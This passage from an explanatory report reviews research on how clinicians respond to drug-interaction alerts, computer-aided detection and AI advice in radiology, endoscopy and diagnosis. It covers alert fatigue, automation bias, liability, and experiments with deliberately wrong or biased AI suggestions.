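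Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, and that one was for flu vaccination, which is seasonal. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and the paper cites an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A decline would also have been hard to detect for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

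The timing of an alert also affects whether clinicians heed it. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described dismissing alerts that appeared on opening a patient's chart, because they interrupted a different task. Another participant, who had stopped relying on the alerts, reported no fatigue.

### Removing and ranking alerts

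If the number of alerts were the main problem, removing weak ones should make prescribers pay more attention to the rest. The Baltimore hospital tried this in 2014 by switching off interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The researchers compared the five months before and after, focusing on orders that triggered a single alert so that they could tell which alert the prescriber was responding to.

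| Orders with a single alert | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this may be because prescribers had always accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones. They paid no more attention to other kinds of alert. The hospital avoided nearly 15,000 interruptions, but prescribers accepted 223 fewer interaction alerts, so they may have lost some useful warnings. The researchers did not measure whether patients came to harm.

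Another approach is tiering, in which more dangerous drug combinations trigger more forceful alerts. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals using data from 2004. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without. The 100% rate suggests that clinicians may have been unable to refuse these alerts. If so, the comparison shows the effect of blocking orders rather than of ranking alerts.

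Hospitals could also use patients' histories to remove false positives. Masud and colleagues analysed 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The drug exactly matched the recorded allergy in only 9.7% of alerts. Most of the others concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. In 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

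The lower figure is easier to defend because it counts only patients who received the drug after someone had recorded the allergy. The higher one also includes patients who received it only beforehand, and that dose may have caused some of their reactions. Even for the lower figure, the researchers inferred from administration records that patients tolerated the drug, without checking what happened next. They did not remove any alerts, so it is unknown how removing them would affect prescribers.

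Their data also suggest that prescribers hardly distinguished between alerts. They overrode 98.8% of alerts about drugs the patient had no record of receiving, almost the same rate as for drugs the patient had taken before. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers they often anticipated the alerts and picked a meaningless reason for overriding them. Removing half the alerts would save time but might not change that habit.

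### The hard stop that delayed treatment

Making alerts harder to override changes what prescribers do. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard stop, an alert that is difficult to override, at two Philadelphia hospitals. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises the trial. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both greatly increases the risk of bleeding.

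The researchers assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The alert blocked the order, and clinicians could get round it only by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians did not re-enter the order within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the times the software recorded that the alert would have appeared in the control group.

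The ethics board had initially questioned whether it was right to withhold the alert from the control group. It later stopped the trial because four of the 52 patients whose orders had triggered the alert did not get a drug when they should have. Two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. A third received the antibiotic three days late, and a fourth, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment when it was needed. The patients' records showed no resulting infection or clot.

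The trial's measure of success counted abandoning a necessary order the same as abandoning a dangerous one. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed how many patients bled after taking both drugs. A block might still be justified for a combination that is almost never appropriate, but this one sometimes was, so the hospital needed a quick way to let appropriate orders through.

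The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily. This is consistent with desensitisation, although clinicians may also have learned to get round the alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that randomised trials support interruptive alerts. Studies of passive alerts also reported benefits, but none was randomised.

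### When no alert appears

Override studies examine alerts, so they miss dangerous orders that the software fails to flag. They also don't show whether prescribers become less careful when they expect a computer to check their work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) examined both problems in a simulation.

Researchers asked 120 medical students in the final two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one clear and potentially harmful error. The students worked without alerts for three patients, with correct alerts for three, and with faulty alerts for three. The faulty alerts missed the real error and warned about a safe drug instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check a drug reference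 built into the system.

| Share of scenarios | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the real error | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

This is amplification, but the result does not isolate the effect of the missing alert, because the false warning may also have drawn attention away from the real error. Interruptions and longer, more complicated cases made no significant difference.

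With both kinds of mistake weighted equally, correct alerts prevented about 0.43 mistakes per scenario and faulty ones added about 0.86. Alerts like these would therefore do net harm if they failed in more than a third of such scenarios. Real software would do net harm at a lower failure rate, because most real orders contain no error for a correct alert to prevent, but any order can trigger a false alarm.

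The students followed nearly two-thirds of the false alarms, while hospital prescribers override most alerts of every kind. The students had less experience, but they also had little reason to distrust the software, because they saw few alerts and the researchers had described the alerts as highly accurate. Working prescribers see many alerts and learn that most are irrelevant. The same kind of warning can therefore lead to overreliance in one setting and underreliance in another.

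### Filters that learn from patient records

Machine learning could make alerts more relevant by using details that fixed rules ignore. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware, a commercial system in use at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software. Its alerts were five times as relevant and led to over eight times as many prescription changes.

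If these comparisons are per alert, MedAware produced only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts in total. That could still be an improvement if the old software's relevant alerts were mostly repeats, or if prescribers had been ignoring them. MedAware also flags different problems. In a test at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample clinically valid, a far higher share than in Seoul, but that figure does not measure how many dangerous orders the system missed.

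Other filters are at an earlier stage. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes HELIOT, a prototype that reads doctors' notes about past reactions and checks which drugs the patient has tolerated. It outperformed conventional rules, but the test used synthetic patients. A system like this could also suggest downgrading a recorded allergy, which would affect every later prescription. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that the evidence for filters that learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts comes from single-site feasibility studies. Such a filter could also learn prescribers' mistakes. If it had been trained on the Boston prescribers' responses to kidney alerts, for example, it might have suppressed the warnings that they were wrong to reject.

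Prescribers who come to trust better alerts may miss more of the errors that trigger no alert, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' study did. Trials of these filters therefore need to count the dangerous orders that go through without an alert, as well as the alerts that prescribers accept.

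## Radiologists and endoscopists reading images with AI

In the late 1990s, American clinics began to buy computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, or breast X-ray, after a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical scans, had looked at it. These marks were much like irrelevant drug alerts. Most fell on healthy tissue, so radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of them.

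Radiologists did not dismiss enough of the false marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD). In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported that clinics recalled women for further tests after 10.1% of screening mammograms before adopting CAD and 13.2% afterwards. The clinics found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both periods. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms read with or without CAD and found that CAD did not improve accuracy. Radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it missed more cancers when they used it.

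The effect of CAD seems to depend on the radiologist's skill. In 2013 Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms both with and without CAD. On the easier cancers, most of which CAD marked, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more with its help. On the 15 hardest cancers, the six most skilled readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer with CAD, perhaps because they took a missing mark as reassurance. Six readers is a very small group, and the researchers used the same data to divide the readers by skill. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a faulty adviser harms the best readers least.

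### Experience and wrong advice

A better-known experiment suggests that experience does protect people, though only partly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this design.

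| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two in proportion to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the most experienced group did better than that, by a small margin. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced and rejected slightly fewer correct suggestions, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not simply more sceptical.

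Nobody read these mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment cannot prove amplification. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions could have been harder than the rest, although difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, an error rate that would make an AI a poor product.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries with and without AI. Where the AI had flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings on their own but in only 7 with the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

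Radiologists who interpret a scan correctly may still follow an AI's error when deciding how to manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists on breast images with risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees saw a wrong estimate but still chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A study that scored only the category would have counted those cases as caught errors.

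### An AI more accurate than most radiologists

Experiments designed to test responses to wrong advice cannot show whether a good AI helps overall. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both.

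The AI was a working model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored the radiologists and the AI against the averaged judgement of five chest specialists, who had also seen the clinical history.

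On its own, the AI matched the specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did. The radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, since seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Yet showing them the AI's predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%.

This average combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but hurt the performance of those who would have been confident that a finding was absent. People who weigh evidence correctly should not do worse, on average, when they have more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how radiologists combined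 the AI's predictions with their own views.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Their model works with odds, which are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. Taking logarithms allows separate pieces of evidence to be added:

log-odds after seeing the AI = d × own log-odds + b × evidence from the AI.

For someone who weighs all the information correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the last term includes only what the AI adds to what that person already knows. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion. The radiologists also acted as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

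Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain lung infection. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of infection at 40%, while an AI that examined the same shadow puts it at 25%. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure when a shadow comes from an infection, its 25% is mild evidence against infection. If 25% of past patients with this pair of estimates had the infection, the AI's estimate should halve the radiologist's odds, from 2:3 to 1:3. Without the radiologist's reading, the same estimate would be evidence for infection, because it is well above 10%, and it would triple the odds from 1:9 to 1:3.

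The radiologist's own log-odds are −0.41. The AI's evidence is worth −0.69 if the radiologist interprets it correctly, and +1.10 if the radiologist treats it as independent. Setting d to 1 for simplicity gives these results:

| How the radiologist uses the AI's 25% | Log-odds | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | −0.41 − 0.69 = −1.10 | 25% |
| Gives it too little weight | −0.41 − (0.26 × 0.69) = −0.59 | 36% |
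| Treats it as independent | −0.41 + 1.10 = 0.69 | 67% |
| Makes both mistakes | −0.41 + (0.26 × 1.10) = −0.12 | 47% |

Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but still moves the estimate in the right direction, whereas treating it as independent moves the estimate in the wrong direction. A radiologist who makes both mistakes ends at 47%. If they order follow-up for anything above 45%, they order a test that they would rightly have skipped without the AI. Underweighting the AI limits the damage here, so training radiologists only to trust it more would make cases like this worse.

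Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' unaided estimates by how the independence mistake would affect them, then measured how the AI changed the average error.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of estimates | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without overshooting | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
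| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel out. This explains how an AI that outperformed most radiologists could leave their average performance unchanged. It also supports giving some cases to the AI alone and others to people alone, which a later section compares across tasks.

The experiment has limits. The radiologists had instructions, fifty worked examples and some performance figures for the AI, but no feedback on their own cases, so they had little chance to learn when to trust it. The AI was also an academic model first published in 2019. A more accurate model would mislead fewer radiologists, even if they kept making both mistakes.

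### Which radiologists gain

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined which radiologists benefit from AI, using 140 radiologists from the same research project. The effect of AI varied widely from one radiologist to another, but years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more, either. These results give hospitals little reason to reserve AI for inexperienced radiologists.

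This result can be consistent with that of Dratsch and colleagues, who measured how well people resisted wrong advice, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of right and wrong advice together. Experienced radiologists lose less accuracy when the AI is wrong, but they also gain less when it is right, because they would have read more of those cases correctly anyway. For example, over 100 scans, a novice might gain ten correct readings from the AI's right advice and lose eight to its wrong advice, while an expert might gain four and lose two. Both would end up with two more correct readings, even though wrong advice misled the novice four times as often.

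The format of the advice may also have mattered, because a reader can simply copy a single suggested category but has to decide what to do with each probability in a list. Dratsch and colleagues also made the first ten suggestions correct, which may have made the less experienced radiologists especially trusting.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and found a better predictor of who gains from AI. Martin measured each radiologist's accuracy without AI and their calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched that accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than others with similar calibration, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. People who know how often they are wrong are presumably better at deciding when to follow the AI's advice.

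These differences are small. One standard deviation of calibration corresponded to roughly half a percentage point of extra improvement, about the same as the average gain across the 15 findings Martin studied. Neither relationship was statistically significant in Martin's approximation of Yu and colleagues' smaller sample. A hospital could not use these differences to decide who should have the software.

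Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, do not show AI closing the gap between junior and senior doctors. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), on a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either group. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), junior doctors with AI remained less accurate than senior doctors with AI, after adjustment for scan type.

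### Breast screening with modern AI

Two large studies of AI in national screening programmes had much better results than studies of CAD. Both programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms.

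| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

In MASAI, the AI-supported group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, nearly one extra cancer for every extra recall. In Fenton and colleagues' study of computer-aided detection (CAD), by contrast, about 31 extra recalls per 1,000 mammograms led to almost no extra cancers being found. Radiologists in MASAI's AI-supported group also did 44% fewer readings.

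Finding more cancers does not help women if the additional ones would never have caused harm. In early 2026 the MASAI researchers therefore reported interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include many that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that radiologists with AI missed many more dangerous tumours than those without it.

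The German PRAIM study, which Nora Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). They chose which mammograms to read with AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not remove.

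In PRAIM, if a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. This happened in 3,959 examinations, or 1.5% of those in the AI group. Radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of these cases (27%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

The total gain of about one cancer per 1,000 women amounts to roughly 260 cancers, so these alerts may account for most of it. They probably do not account for all 204 diagnoses, because the second radiologist would have found some of those cancers anyway. The figures also do not show how many of the 2,882 rejected alerts were correct, since most of the women concerned presumably had no further tests.

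The alerts had an advantage over CAD marks because they were rare and appeared only when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. The radiologist had also recorded a judgement before seeing the alert, which is a form of cognitive forcing. An alert could lead the radiologist to reconsider a normal reading, but not to dismiss a tumour they had already reported. However, PRAIM's AI also labelled many mammograms as normal from the start, and those labels could have led radiologists to dismiss tumours.

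### How disagreement changes over time

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines hospital records of 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, from an American hospital system that introduced AI between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it reported no clot and 84% of the time when it reported one. They rejected 30% of its reported clots in the first year and 12% in the second, and the rate then levelled off.

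Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. The records don't show which, because the value of agreement depends on how accurate the advice was. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which similar systems detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If this AI were no better, and 15% of patients had a clot, only about 53% of its reported clots would be real. Accepting 88% of its reports would mean giving blood thinners to many patients who had no clot. If the AI were much more accurate, the same acceptance rate could be ideal. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the AI, which is mildly reassuring.

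Experience had no clear relationship with agreement here either. Agreement varied far more between individuals. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, and others rejected almost none. Those who opened a moderate share of the AI's alerts agreed with it most often (91% of the time), while those who opened few and those who opened many both agreed 81% of the time. This suggests that some disagreed because they ignored the AI and others because they examined its findings closely.

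### Detection after AI use

People who rely on an adviser could also become worse at working without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported signs of this among 19 endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres had introduced AI that draws a box around possible polyps on the video, but the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it.

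The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. If AI use caused the drop, these doctors' long experience did not prevent it.

There are good reasons to doubt that using AI caused the decline. The researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain it. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, which nobody can rule out without knowing how many the endoscopists missed in each group.

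Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A change in habit is more plausible. Endoscopists used to waiting for a box on the screen may have searched less actively during procedures without AI, as people do when they take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is there. Such a habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by randomly assigning endoscopists to AI and continuing to test them after taking it away.

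### Liability for disagreeing with AI

Radiologists have a further reason to accept an AI's findings, because disagreeing could put them in legal jeopardy. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who asked members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) gives more of the results.

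| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In a second case, where the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had found, 79% of participants sided with the patient. Fewer blamed the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, so telling jurors how often it raises false alarms could make it legally safer for radiologists to reject them.

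The radiologist was wrong in every version, so these results do not describe the ordinary risk of disagreeing with AI. Most rejected false alarms never lead to a lawsuit, but a radiologist cannot know in advance which dismissed findings will. Accepting a false alarm usually means a further scan and some anxiety for the patient, while rejecting a true finding can end in court with the AI's finding as evidence. Bernstein fears that radiologists will respond by ordering unnecessary tests. That would lower their catch rate for false alarms even if they recognised every one.

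Some endoscopists also worry about accountability when AI contributes to a misdiagnosis. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) reports this concern among 132 of 275 respondents in four surveys, though the share ranged from 12% to 85% by survey.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may give radiologists some protection from liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment by the same group with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result. Many radiologists don't have time to read every scan twice. An arrangement like PRAIM's might take less time, because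 its alerts required a second look only when the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

Whether jurors fault a doctor for rejecting AI advice depends partly on whether the advice was standard. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany to judge a doctor treating a cancer patient, who was harmed by the chemotherapy dose in every version of the case. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting its advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (5.45 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale). When it had recommended an unusual dose, they rated the two choices about equally. German doctors, whose opinions carry great weight in their country's malpractice cases, showed a similar pattern.

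In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on the wording, such a law might protect a doctor who follows wrong advice but not one who rejects correct advice. That would give doctors another reason to accept whatever the AI recommends.

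## Doctors and patients consulting AI about a diagnosis

An AI that reads scans usually returns a mark, a score or a category. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to a written description of a patient with a diagnosis and an argument for it. The argument gives a doctor more to check, but it can also make a wrong diagnosis sound well supported.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions

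In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when such an argument is wrong. Their trial appeared in NEJM AI in 2026, after a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The suggestions were error-free for half the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

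*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a diagnostic error by an AI. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse as the day wore on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, but there was none in the case file. A physician could catch this error by recognising what the antibodies meant, or simply by checking the file for the test result.

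Three physicians scored the diagnoses each participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The physicians did not know which group an answer came from.

| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because only half of the second group's suggestions contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the share of correct first choices on the other three fell from about 90% to about 62%. The effect on physicians who read the errors was probably larger, since, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

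Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training helped. It also had no group working unaided, so it compares wrong advice only with right advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 85%, the planted errors lowered physicians' scores, which would be amplification. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed suggestions did no net harm and the error-free ones helped.

Another possible objection is that the trial may have measured the effect of misinformation in general, not automation bias. A physician might have been just as ready to believe a colleague or a textbook that suggested ALS. To test this, researchers would need to give some physicians the same errors under a colleague's name. The answer affects the remedy, because teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI will do little if they would have believed the same errors from any source.

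### What doctors do without the advice

Several earlier studies did measure how doctors perform without AI. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a 2021 trial, some physicians received a list of possible diagnoses from an AI, and others judged the same written cases without it. The list included the right diagnosis in half the cases.

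| Correct diagnoses | With the AI's list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| List included the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| List lacked the right diagnosis | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Physicians who saw the AI's list did 53 percentage points worse when it was wrong than when it was right, but physicians who never saw it also did worse on those cases, by 34 points. Most of the gap therefore arose because the cases the AI got wrong were harder for people too. Neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant, so the trial is consistent with a wrong list doing moderate harm or none.

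Wrong AI advice can do more damage in easier cases. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by almost six points.

The largest of these studies, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, appeared in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, as a baseline, and then six with an AI's predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from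 deliberately biased models. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had thought these explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

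| Change from the 73% baseline | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The 11-point loss is measured against the clinicians' own unaided accuracy, so the clinicians amplified the AI's errors. Most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that the patient did not have. The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points. A clinician who sees bright patches over the ribs has to know that pneumonia would not show up there and conclude that the prediction is worthless, rather than that the model has found something subtle.

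Without heatmaps, a biased prediction lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as a standard prediction raised it. If the effects were the same elsewhere, an AI that was biased for more than about one patient in five would leave clinicians less accurate than they were alone. This estimate is rough because the study used a web survey and only two baseline cases, always shown first. A real bias would also concentrate the harm in particular groups, so a model that underdiagnosed heart failure in women could improve a hospital's average accuracy while making its diagnoses of women worse.

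Researchers have tried other remedies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a nudge on 72 physicians. Bihorac mentions an experiment with heart-sound recordings in which making physicians record their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. A later section covers such experiments.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

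A doctor who cannot spot a wrong prediction when it is made might still learn from what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second.

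| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness as doctors judged it, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's effectiveness as doctors judged it, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer, on the same scale of 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |

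In the first experiment, the label led doctors to treat about ten fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the other 30. Going without treatment lowered each of these patients' chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five more of them stayed ill.

Following the labels also made them seem accurate. Because doctors gave the drug to fewer "less sensitive" patients, only about 48% of that group would have recovered, compared with 65% of the other group. To notice that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare treated patients across the two groups. A hospital that checked its AI against patients' outcomes could make the same mistake if the AI's advice had affected who received treatment.

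This explanation does not work for the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctor did. To discover that the drug was useless, doctors had to leave enough patients untreated to see that they recovered just as often. The average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. The experiment had no group of doctors who saw no labels, so it cannot show how much of the doctors' belief in the drug came from the AI. But the two groups of patients differed only in their labels, so the labels must account for the 20-point gap in the doctors' judgements.

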